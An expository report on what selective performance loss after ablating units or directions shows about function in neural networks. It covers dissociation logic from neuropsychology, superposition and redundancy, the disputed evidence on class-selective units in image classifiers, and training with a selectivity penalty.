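# What Selective Loss After Ablation Shows About Function in Neural Networks With Superposition and Distributed Features

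## Ablation and the inference from selective loss to function

Ablation is an experiment in which a researcher disables one part of a trained neural network and measures which abilities the network loses. Neuroscientists similarly study the effects of brain damage, though Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that silencing a single neuron is much easier in a network than in a brain. Often only one ability suffers, and researchers conclude that the disabled part is responsible for it. Whether this conclusion follows depends on how the network's work is distributed across its parts and on how the ablation affects the remaining parts.

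### Networks, components and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units (neurons), and each unit computes a single number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before it. Numbers called weights determine how strongly one unit affects another. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the outputs, but nobody assigns a role to any particular unit. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same unit at every position in the image, and researchers usually treat the resulting map of activations as one unit.

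Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLP blocks, which are made of ordinary units, work on one position at a time. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks in each of five small language models, and between 229,376 and 350,208 units inside the blocks. Any of these can influence any later component because they all add to the same vector.

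The activations of a layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction is a line in this space. It may lie along the axis of one unit or combine many units in fixed proportions, and researchers can remove it by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. They study directions because of a working hypothesis that networks represent features as directions, which need not line up with units. Features are properties of the input, such as a curve in an image or the language of a text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this hypothesis in detail.

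To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or the component's average over many inputs, and runs the rest of the network as usual.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found an unusually selective loss after ablation in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and, for each task, ranked the units of six language models by their estimated effect on the answer. They then overwrote the top 0.1% of units for one task with values from a variant of the same problem that had a different answer, and tested the model on the other tasks. Using zeros or averages instead gave similar results. Overwriting the units for a language task cut accuracy on other language tasks by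 20.4% on average, and accuracy in the other three domains by less than 0.5%. The damaged models made grammatical mistakes but reasoned largely as before.

### Single and double dissociation

Losing language while keeping reasoning is a single dissociation, in which removing a component harms task A and leaves task B largely intact. A double dissociation also requires a second component whose removal harms B more than A. Han and colleagues found both. When they disabled the units for physical reasoning, accuracy fell by 16.0% on other physical tasks and by 4.1% elsewhere, and the models still wrote well-formed sentences but reasoned badly.

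Both terms come from the study of people with brain damage. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced double dissociation in 1955 because, as Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation*, a single dissociation might mean only that one task is more vulnerable to damage than another. For example, after surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat strings of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet learned new material normally. Together, the two cases were evidence against the dominant model of memory at the time, in which everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. Inferring how the healthy mind works from a damaged patient requires an assumption that Max Coltheart named subtractivity, which is that damage can delete or impair parts of the system but cannot add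 new ones, so the rest works as before. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, regard this as the only assumption specific to inference from damage, and note that critics attack it by pointing to the brain's ability to reorganise.

An ablated network satisfies subtractivity in the sense that its remaining weights stay the same, so the network relearns nothing. It can still violate subtractivity in what it computes, because removing a part changes the inputs to later components, which may then do more than they did before or do something different.

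Even a double dissociation can wrongly suggest that two tasks use separate systems. Suppose a single system serves both A and B. Mild damage lowers accuracy by 5 points on A and 20 on B, while severe damage lowers it by 80 on A and 40 on B. Mild damage looks like a loss of B and severe damage like a loss of A, though only the amount of damage differs. Following another neuropsychologist, Tim Shallice, Davies proposes comparing the two lesions within each task. Removing component X must hurt A more than removing component Y does, and removing Y must hurt B more than removing X does. The example above fails this test because severe damage is worse for both tasks. Han and colleagues' results pass because performance in each domain fell far more when its own units were removed than when another domain's were.

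### Four claims of rising strength

A researcher who observes a selective loss might mean any of four things by saying that the component "does" the task.

1. Performance depends on the component under this intervention.
2. The dependence is selective for one task.
3. The component plays this role when the network runs intact.
4. The component implements a separable function, that is, a computation that one component carries out, that a researcher can remove without disturbing others, and that holds across inputs and methods of removal.

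Claim 1 reports an experiment: with this component replaced in this way, on these inputs, performance fell. It still needs a control, because removing any large enough piece of a network does some damage. Li and Subramani studied circuits, small sets of components that an automatic method picks out as responsible for a task. For each circuit they drew a random set of other components, equal in number and with the same mix of heads and blocks, and defined

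necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model.

A positive score means that the circuit matters more than its size alone would predict.

The phrase "under this intervention" matters when the component is a direction. Researchers often find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from the activations. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that after the probe's direction is ablated, a new probe trained on the ablated activations can still read the property. If performance then holds up, the network may be using the information that remains. Claim 1 therefore applies only to the direction that the researcher removed, and the experiment does not show whether the network needs the information.

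To reach claim 2, a researcher has to test other tasks, since a component can be vital to one task because it is vital to all. Li and Subramani found that on most of their six tasks, removing a task's circuit of heads and blocks did more harm than removing a random set. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much harm, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. When they built circuits from single units instead, removing a task's own circuit harmed performance on it far more than removing any other task's circuit. A loss that looks selective between two tasks can also turn out to be general when someone tests a third, which is a reason to give more weight to a battery of 46 tasks than to a pair.

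Claim 3 is an inference from the damaged network to the intact one. Imagine a unit whose activation is always close to 5, whatever the input. Later units that serve task A have weights tuned to that constant, and those that serve task B ignore it. Setting the unit to zero ruins performance on A without affecting B, so claims 1 and 2 are both true. Yet in the intact network the unit is only a fixed offset that doesn't distinguish one input from another. Replacing its activation with the average would change almost nothing, so the loss came from using zero as the replacement value.

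A component can satisfy all of this and still fall short of claim 4. In the best-known example, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor of an early Atari games console. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and tested whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped every game. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but those transistors belong to simple circuits, such as one that adds two binary digits, and aren't specific to any game. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong presumably helps run it in the intact chip too, so claim 3 is plausible, but claim 4 is false for the function "running Donkey Kong".

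The tasks are partly at fault. Jonas and Kording concede that lesions would have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. A game uses many operations, so it is a poor test of any one function. Researchers who ablate language models face the same difficulty, because answering a physics question or making a verb agree with its subject also uses many operations.

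A double dissociation narrows the gap between claims 3 and 4 but does not close it. The psychologist Chater describes two mechanisms that overlap almost completely, except for one tiny part of each. Damaging each of those parts separately produces a double dissociation between the tasks. In Shallice's example, one patient is blind at 15 degrees from the centre of gaze but sees well at 9 degrees, and another shows the reverse. Yet the cells for the two places do the same job for different patches of the visual field. Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate modules only when they are the best available explanation, and that it never proves them deductively.

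### What can break the inference

Inferring a component's function from what a trained network loses without that component can lead to wrong conclusions for three reasons: a component can serve several functions, other components can compensate for its loss, and ablation can produce internal states that don't otherwise occur.

Sharing takes several forms that are easy to confuse. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere somewhat with one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that a single decoder can read each feature back to a stated accuracy, so overlap between directions is not enough to establish superposition. A representation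 is distributed if a pattern over many units carries each feature.

Polysemantic units can arise without superposition. For example, two units can encode features with values *a* and *b* through the activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Both units respond to both features, but there are only as many features as units, and the feature directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal. A later layer can recover each value exactly, since half the sum of the activations is *a* and half the difference is *b*. Setting the first unit to zero changes the estimate of *a* to (*a* − *b*)/2 and that of *b* to (*b* − *a*)/2, so the ablation damages both features equally and shows no selectivity. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead eliminates *a* and leaves *b* intact. The function is therefore separable, but the component that carries it is a direction spanning both units rather than a single unit. *Finding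 Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) observes that such rotated features are to be expected where nothing in the architecture encourages features to align with single units, and the residual stream is one example.

The same paper sketches the opposite arrangement, in which superposition occurs without distribution. Each of 100 units represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, and no other unit represents either feature. A researcher who ablates one of these units and tests the network only on code will find a selective loss but miss the unit's role in representing romance novels.

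Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found the rotated case in trained networks. They studied a recurrent network (one that processes its input step by step) that had learned two unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. Ablating the units that seemed most specialised scored 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. They then searched for a rotation of the activation space that would separate the tasks, zeroed one group of the rotated coordinates at every time step, and rotated back. The score rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when they allowed directions that are not at right angles. In a second network, with a different activation function, ablating units without any rotation scored 0.59. Because the search was designed to separate these two tasks, a positive score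 shows only that a separating set of directions exists, not that the network's computation divides along them in general. The score of zero for units is still a reason not to treat a failed dissociation as proof that the functions are inseparable.

Redundancy, where any of several components can support the same output, causes a different error. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe two heads that do the same work. Removing either one barely affects performance, but removing both greatly reduces it, so neither head has an importance of its own that a single ablation could measure. Such redundancy is common, and Barrett and colleagues cite ablation studies in which more than 85% of a network's parameters could be removed with minimal loss of performance. A small loss is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing in the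 intact network. A large loss may reflect only the absence of a backup, so if two components do equal work and only one has a backup, the other looks more specialized.

The remaining problem is the replacement value. It may be off-distribution, meaning that ordinary inputs do not produce it and the later components were not trained on it. Zero is off-distribution for the unit whose activation is always near 5. Using the average activation instead reduces this risk, as Kadem and Zheng note, but does not remove it. A unit that is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the other half has an average of 5, a value it never takes. When later components fail on such a value, the researcher is partly measuring how badly they handle unfamiliar activations, and the failure can be selective simply because one task relies on those components more.

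## Removing class-selective units from trained image classifiers

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bedroom" or "waterfall". Some of its units respond strongly to pictures of one class and weakly to the rest, which suggests that each of these units helps the network recognise its preferred class. In 2018 two research groups tested this by ablation and drew nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because one measured performance over all classes together and the other measured it for each class separately.

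### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, borrowed a measure of preference from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images of each class and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) ÷ (μ_max + μ_−max)

where μ_max is the average for the class that activates the unit most and μ_−max is the average over all other classes. For a convolutional unit they first averaged over positions in the image. Activations in these networks are never negative, so the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.5. In general, a score of *s* means that the preferred class activates the unit (1 + *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*) times as strongly as the others do, which is three times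 for a score of 0.5 and nineteen times for 0.9.

A unit with a low selectivity score can still be informative. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) describes an extreme case with two classes and two units, each either on or off. The image belongs to one class if the units differ and to the other if they match. Each unit is on for half the images in each class, so both score 0. Yet switching off either unit reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is chance.

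A unit can have a high selectivity index and still respond to several classes. Suppose a unit in a network with 1,000 classes has an average activation of 10 on each of ten classes and 0 on the other 990. Its average over all classes except the preferred one is 90 ÷ 999, or about 0.09, which gives an index of 0.98. If the ten classes have nothing in common, the unit is polysemantic, yet its index is close to the 1 that a unit responding to only one class would get.

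### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: a small fully connected one trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They set one unit at a time to zero, having found that this did less damage than setting it to its average activation, and recorded how much the loss rose on test images. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, averaged here over images of all classes.

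Morcos and colleagues ranked units by selectivity and by the damage caused by removing them, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The correlation would be high if the most selective units mattered most. On MNIST it was 0.095, so the rankings were almost unrelated, and removing many of the highly selective units did little harm. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units had no more effect than removing unselective ones. When the correlation was computed for each layer separately, the early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. The results were much the same with mutual information, a measure that also credits a unit for information about several classes.

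They also suggested that highly selective units may harm performance. Part of their reason was their finding that batch normalisation, a widely used training technique that rescales activations and improves networks, also makes units less selective. They presented this as a possibility that needed further work, and it led to later experiments that trained networks to have less selective units. They also warned that researchers who study a network through its most selective units, for example by synthesising the image that excites each one most, may be misled about how the network works.

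### Damage to single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with a different measure of damage. One of their networks was AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional classifier, trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. A unit in its fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

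A large loss on a few classes is compatible with a small fall in overall accuracy because the test set has 200 images for each of the 365 classes, 73,000 in all, which makes overall accuracy the plain average of the class accuracies. Accuracy falls by 23 points on youth hostel (46 of 200 images) and 15 points on bedroom (30 of 200). Together these losses lower the average by (23 + 15) ÷ 365 = 0.10 points, about half of the observed fall. Even if removing a unit took one class from 100% to 0% and left the others unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by only 100 ÷ 365 = 0.27 points. Gains of 3.8 points on each of ten other classes would fully offset the youth hostel and bedroom losses. Zhou and colleagues saw a few classes improve slightly after most ablations, with no evident connection to what the unit responds to.

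By contrast, if removing a unit lowers accuracy on every class by one point, overall accuracy also falls by one point, which is ten times the combined effect of the youth hostel and bedroom losses. Ranking units by overall damage therefore almost automatically puts unselective units higher. We would expect a correlation near or below zero between selectivity and overall damage even if every selective unit were vital to its own class.

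Other units show a similar pattern to the bed unit. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

These figures need a control because each is the largest of 365 changes. Almost any disturbance will push some images across a class boundary, so the worst-hit of 365 classes will show a loss even if the disturbance isn't specific to that class. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, so that each ablation took a small slice from many units. The worst-hit class lost less than when they removed a single unit, so the concentration of damage on a few classes is partly a property of the units themselves.

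They also removed several units in sequence, choosing at each step the unit whose removal hurt a given class most. On average, the class lost about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. Because they chose units by how much damage their removal caused, the comparison with random units is biased toward showing a large difference. The result shows that the support for a class is concentrated in a few units, but not that a researcher could find those units by looking for selective ones.

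How much a class depends on a single unit varies with how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout, which switches off random units during training, in the fifth layer. Removing any one unit from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-affected class, though removing one from the fourth layer did more. The retrained network was only 2% less accurate, so a network can classify images nearly as well without relying on single fifth-layer units for particular classes.

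### How well selectivity predicts the damage

Morcos and Barrett, who co-wrote the original study, responded in their 2018 review with Macke. They accept that a unit's selectivity is related to the damage its removal does to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues had described this relationship as particularly strong, but Barrett and colleagues put the correlation at only about −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranks. The correlation is negative because Zhou and colleagues recorded losses as negative changes in accuracy, so removing more selective units tends to do more damage. Barrett and colleagues conclude that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes and many others were unimportant.

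Selectivity also only partly predicts which class a unit's removal will damage most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On units from networks the classifier had not seen, it was right 38% of the time, far above the 0.3% expected from random guessing. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) also notes that the damaged class is not always the one the unit prefers.

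A unit may respond to something that several classes share. For example, beds appear in the Places365 classes for bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, but "bed" is not itself a class. In a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background impaired recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common except that lettering helps to identify them. A class selectivity index assigns such a unit to the class that activates it most, which may not be the class that depends on it most.

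Some classes may also lose more accuracy because they are more vulnerable to disturbance. Accuracy changes only when an image crosses the boundary to another class, so a small disturbance will cause many errors in a class whose images lie close to a boundary. Youth hostels may suffer more than bedrooms because they are easier to mistake for something else. Teuber introduced double dissociation to address this problem. Removing the waterfall unit most harmed accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, while removing the bed unit most harmed accuracy on rooms for sleeping. This is very probably a double dissociation, and a general fragility of youth hostels cannot explain the whole pattern.

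Redundancy further weakens the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. If five units respond to waterfalls and any three are enough to recognize them, each has a high selectivity index, but removing any one alone does little damage. Leavitt and Morcos regard this as a basic limitation of removing units one at a time.

### Comparing units within and across layers

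Amjad and colleagues tried to get around redundancy by removing many units cumulatively. They ranked a network's units by some measure, removed them one by one from the bottom or the top of the ranking, and compared the growth in error with that from removing units in random order. If a high rank indicates importance, removing the highest-ranked units should increase error more than random removal, and removing the lowest-ranked units should increase it less. Their networks were small and fully connected, with two hidden layers of 100 units for MNIST and for FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and four larger hidden layers for CIFAR-10. They trained 35 to 50 copies of each network from different random starting points.

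They scored each unit by mutual information and by a version of class selectivity based on how far its activations for one class differ from its activations overall. When they ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, removing the units with the *least* information about the class did more harm than removing units at random. The difference was severe when the network was trained with dropout. Taken at face value, this result is consistent with the conclusion of Morcos and colleagues that informative units are not the important ones.

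But nearly all the low-ranked units were in the first layer. Units there respond to general features, such as strokes, that individually indicate little about which digit is present, and the second layer combines them into features specific to particular digits. Removing the low-ranked units therefore removes the first layer, and with it the input to everything else. The second layer has highly informative units and many spares, so it can lose a good number of them harmlessly. A made-up example with four units shows the effect on a correlation:

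| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |

Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, so the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1. Across all four units it is −0.6, because units in layer 1 have low selectivity but removing them does a lot of damage. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. When Amjad and colleagues ranked and removed units within one layer at a time, the relationship generally became positive, and removing the most selective or informative units did more harm than removing random ones.

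This explains less of the disagreement than it first seems to, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately. They found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones, whereas Amjad and colleagues mostly found a positive one. Their networks also differed in ways that matter. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in all their convolutional networks by default, and Amjad and colleagues report that the relationship is weak when they train with it. They report the same for units with a sigmoid activation function, which squeezes every activation between 0 and 1.

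In a later experiment, *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues removed each of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer of AlexNet and tested the network on ImageNet. The rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was −0.43. In VGG-19, a larger network, it was −0.32, and in the next layer of both networks it was about −0.1. Mixing layers cannot produce these correlations, because each comes from a single layer, but averaging over classes can, because Kanda and colleagues measured the loss over all 1,000 categories. "Unselective" is also relative here, since their example of an unselective unit has a selectivity score of 0.71, which means that its preferred category activates it about six times as strongly as the others do.

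Kanda and colleagues then measured the loss separately for each category. They examined 597 units that were more selective than the median and whose removal lowered the overall loss. Removing one of these units typically raised the loss on its preferred category and lowered it on the others. They infer that selective units help with their own category and interfere with the rest. But the improvement on the other categories is close to guaranteed, because they chose units whose removal lowered the overall loss, and 999 of the 1,000 categories are non-preferred. The higher loss on the preferred category is more informative, since nothing in the choice of units favoured it. When they removed many units at once, the networks that kept a mixture of selective and less selective units did best.

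In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units before the network lost all ability to classify, yet keeping 100 of those 250 was enough for full performance. Whether a given unit in this group is necessary therefore depends on which others remain. Cumulative ablation misses this dependence because no fixed ranking of single units can capture it.

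### Choosing units by response or by effect

Selectivity measures which inputs activate a unit, but not how the unit affects the network's output. A unit that responds only to spiders might have small outgoing weights, or weights that push the network towards another answer. Measures that include a unit's downstream effects have generally done better in recent ablation studies.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated each unit's *contribution* to a network's top answer, which combines how active the unit is with how strongly the answer depends on it. They used a 50-layer convolutional network and 50,000 ImageNet images, and grouped units whose contributions rise and fall together. For the class "black widow", they took the two groups that best matched the class and removed the 2% of units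 with the greatest weight in them. Accuracy on black widows fell greatly, while accuracy on other classes barely changed. When they kept only the selected units, the network could recognise the target class and little else. Across randomly sampled classes, they could abolish a class by removing fewer units when they applied the grouping to contributions than when they applied it to activations. The method worked less well on a vision transformer.

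In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) report a sharper split between what units respond to and what they affect. They studied how a model that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images handles speckle, the grainy noise that radar produces. Most of their experiments restore activations instead of removing them: they run the model on a noisy image but give chosen units their values from the clean one. Restoring 36 units that respond selectively to speckle made the reconstruction slightly worse. Restoring 64 other units in an early layer, chosen by their estimated effect on the result, recovered 44.1% of the quality lost to speckle. Almost all of this gain (96.5%) remained when Singh and Krishna held the speckle-selective units at their noisy values, so choosing units by their response to speckle would have missed the ones that improved the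 reconstruction. The 64 units also mattered on clean images, where replacing their activations with averages did clear damage, while doing the same to comparable sets of units did almost none.

Units chosen for their responses to certain classes can matter to a model's accuracy, though not always on those classes. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, looked for class-specific units in a transformer that processes sound. In a test on recordings of acted speech, they zeroed 22 units that respond to both angry and happy voices. Accuracy fell on those two emotions and changed little on the others, while removing 22 random units had smaller and more scattered effects. In a test with music, they removed 26 units that respond to both classical and jazz. The notable changes were gains in accuracy on country and pop, while removing random units had no effect. Kawamura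 and colleagues suggest that the model had relied too heavily on the shared units and had misclassified other genres as a result. Accuracy on classical and jazz had been 100%, so the model's margin on those genres could have shrunk considerably without changing any answers, and the test could easily have missed this loss.

Ablating a group of units can produce a much more selective loss than ablating a single unit. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) arranged the units of a model for images, sound and text on a two-dimensional sheet and trained it so that neighbouring units respond alike, as neurons in the brain do. When they suppressed the 10% of units in the vision part that were most selective for faces, the model's ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy on bodies,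 scenes and objects was largely preserved. Suppressing the units selective for bodies, scenes or objects left face identification almost intact, which makes it unlikely that faces are just the most fragile category. Conversely, when they drove 15% of the face-selective units towards the activity typical of faces, the model detected a face in nearly every picture.

Removing a whole group also removes the spare units that could compensate for the loss of any one, which probably explains much of the difference from the single-unit results. The conclusion is coarser, though, because near-total loss of face identification shows that the group is necessary but not whether its members all do the same thing or each do a different part of the job. The training objective also encouraged similar units to cluster, although AlKhamissi and colleagues note that researchers can find and ablate selective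 units in ordinary models as well.

How selective a group of units can be depends on how many classes share the layer. The method in *UnAct* (2026) makes a classifier forget a class by turning down the units that are most active for it. In the last block of a network, which has 512 units, the chosen units carried a larger share of the forgotten class's activation than of the remaining classes' activation. The ratio of these shares fell from 4.38 to 3.19 and then 2.54 as more classes shared the block. With more classes, turning down the chosen units removes more of the remaining classes' activation relative to the forgotten class's, as one would expect if units increasingly serve several classes at once.

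Two other studies report large losses from removing selected units, but they bear only on claim 1. In vision transformers, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces connected sets of units that represent a concept. Removing these units lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random units. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks units by the share of their preserved image information that lies in one region, the tail of a Birman cat. The network's probability for the class was 0.61 after the top 70% of units were removed, compared with 0.83 after 70% were removed at random. The latter result also shows how much redundancy a classifier can have. Neither comparison establishes whether other classes were affected as much.

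Zhou and colleagues found that a simpler measure, the sum of a unit's absolute weights, predicted both the overall damage from removing the unit and the damage to the worst-hit class. Weight size is a poor guide to the importance of individual connections, however. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, set single weights to zero in image classifiers and compared the largest 10% of weights with the 10% whose removal did the most harm. The two sets overlapped by about 25% at most.

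### Which claims the bed unit supports

The evidence on the bed unit establishes claim 1. When the unit is set to zero, the network recognises fewer youth hostels and bedrooms, and the control with random directions makes it unlikely that a similar disturbance would have the same effect.

It also supports claim 2, provided that the task is described correctly. The loss is selective for a small set of scenes in which beds are an important clue, not for the class "bedroom", since accuracy falls more for youth hostels. Because Zhou and colleagues tested 365 kinds of scene, this is one of the better-supported cases of selectivity, and an overall accuracy figure would have hidden it.

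Claim 3 is plausible, but the ablation alone does not establish it. Two independent observations support it. The images that activate the unit most show beds, and removing the unit impairs the classes where beds matter. A unit that supplied a constant offset would not respond selectively to beds. Zero is also a fairly ordinary value for a unit that is quiet on most images, though a silent bed unit combined with all the other activity that a bedroom produces may never have occurred in training. Replacing the unit's activation with its value on another image would test this, and so would restoring the unit alone while the network processes a picture without a bed.

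The evidence does not establish claim 4. When Zhou and colleagues removed units in sequence, accuracy on a class became very low only after 10 to 15 removals, so other units probably carry much of the information about bedrooms, and perhaps about beds. They also measured how well the network recognized scenes, not whether it detected beds, and they tried only one replacement value for the removed units' activations. The unit may well respond to beds. To show that detecting beds is its separable function, researchers would need to remove it by more than one method and find each time that the network can no longer detect beds but keeps its other abilities.

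## Training image classifiers without class-selective units

Removing a selective unit from a trained classifier shows whether that classifier depends on the unit, but not whether a classifier has to develop selective units to do the task. Training adjusted every other weight with the unit in place, as Leavitt and Morcos point out, so a network could fail without its selective units even if another network, trained from the start to have none, would do just as well. If removing a unit does no harm, selective units could still be necessary, because other units may be redundant with the one removed.

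*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) notes that ablation studies in deep learning usually leave a part out before training and rarely remove it afterwards. In this report, "ablation" always means removing a part from a trained network, and "retraining" means training a new network without that part.

### A penalty on selectivity

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that depends on how selective the units are:

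loss = classification loss − α × μ_SI

Here μ_SI is the class selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. The sign of α determines whether the extra term penalizes selectivity (negative α) or rewards it (positive α), and its magnitude sets how strongly. With α = −2 and a mean selectivity of 0.35, for example, the term adds 0.7 to the loss, and lowering the mean to 0.1 would reduce that to 0.2. The term excludes the output layer, which has one unit per class and must be selective.

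They trained 20 copies of each of three convolutional networks at each setting. They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Mean selectivity, no penalty | Mean selectivity, with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | none |
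| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% at α = −1 and fell below its starting level only once mean selectivity dropped to about 0.10. In ResNet20, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. A few units could still be very selective when the average is low, but with a mean of 0.011, at most about one unit in eighty could have a score of 0.9.

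Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy much more than penalizing it did. ResNet18's accuracy fell significantly at the smallest reward tested (α = 0.1) and fell to about 25% at α = 5. In ResNet20 the reward also left many units permanently at zero, but this wasn't the only cause of the lost accuracy, which still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos switched to an activation function that keeps units from getting stuck at zero. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce more selectivity than these networks need, and about as much as they can have without losing accuracy.

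The need for class selectivity varies with depth. Penalizing selectivity in only the first three layers improved accuracy in ResNet18 and hardly changed it in ResNet20. Penalizing it in only the last three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point and reduced ResNet20's.

### Selectivity hidden in combinations of units

A network could satisfy the penalty by mixing selective features across units while still keeping them all. Suppose one unit has activation *c*, which is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and another has activation *d*, which is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. Both have a selectivity index of 1. If the network instead uses units with activations 2*c* + *d* and *c* + 2*d*, each index falls to (2 − 1) ÷ (2 + 1) = 0.33, but a later layer can still recover *c* and *d*.

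Leavitt and Morcos used canonical correlation analysis to check whether the penalty had only mixed units linearly. The method compares the activations of two networks on the same images and ignores any reversible linear mixing of units. If the penalty only mixed units, a penalised network would resemble an ordinary one as closely as it resembles another penalised network with a different random start. The resemblance was weaker than that at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at all but the mildest in ResNet18, so mixing cannot be the whole explanation. But the method gives a single distance for a whole layer, so some selective directions could have survived while the rest of the layer changed.

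For a more direct check, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest mean selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew. That is good evidence that the penalty reduced selectivity in general, rather than only moving it from individual units to other directions.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty has less effect there because those layers are close to the output. We should expect some limit of this kind, since the output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations before it, which measures those activations along a direction. The network is accurate only if the right class usually gets the highest score, so any accurate classifier of this kind must have directions near its output that distinguish the classes, regardless of how selective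 its individual units are.

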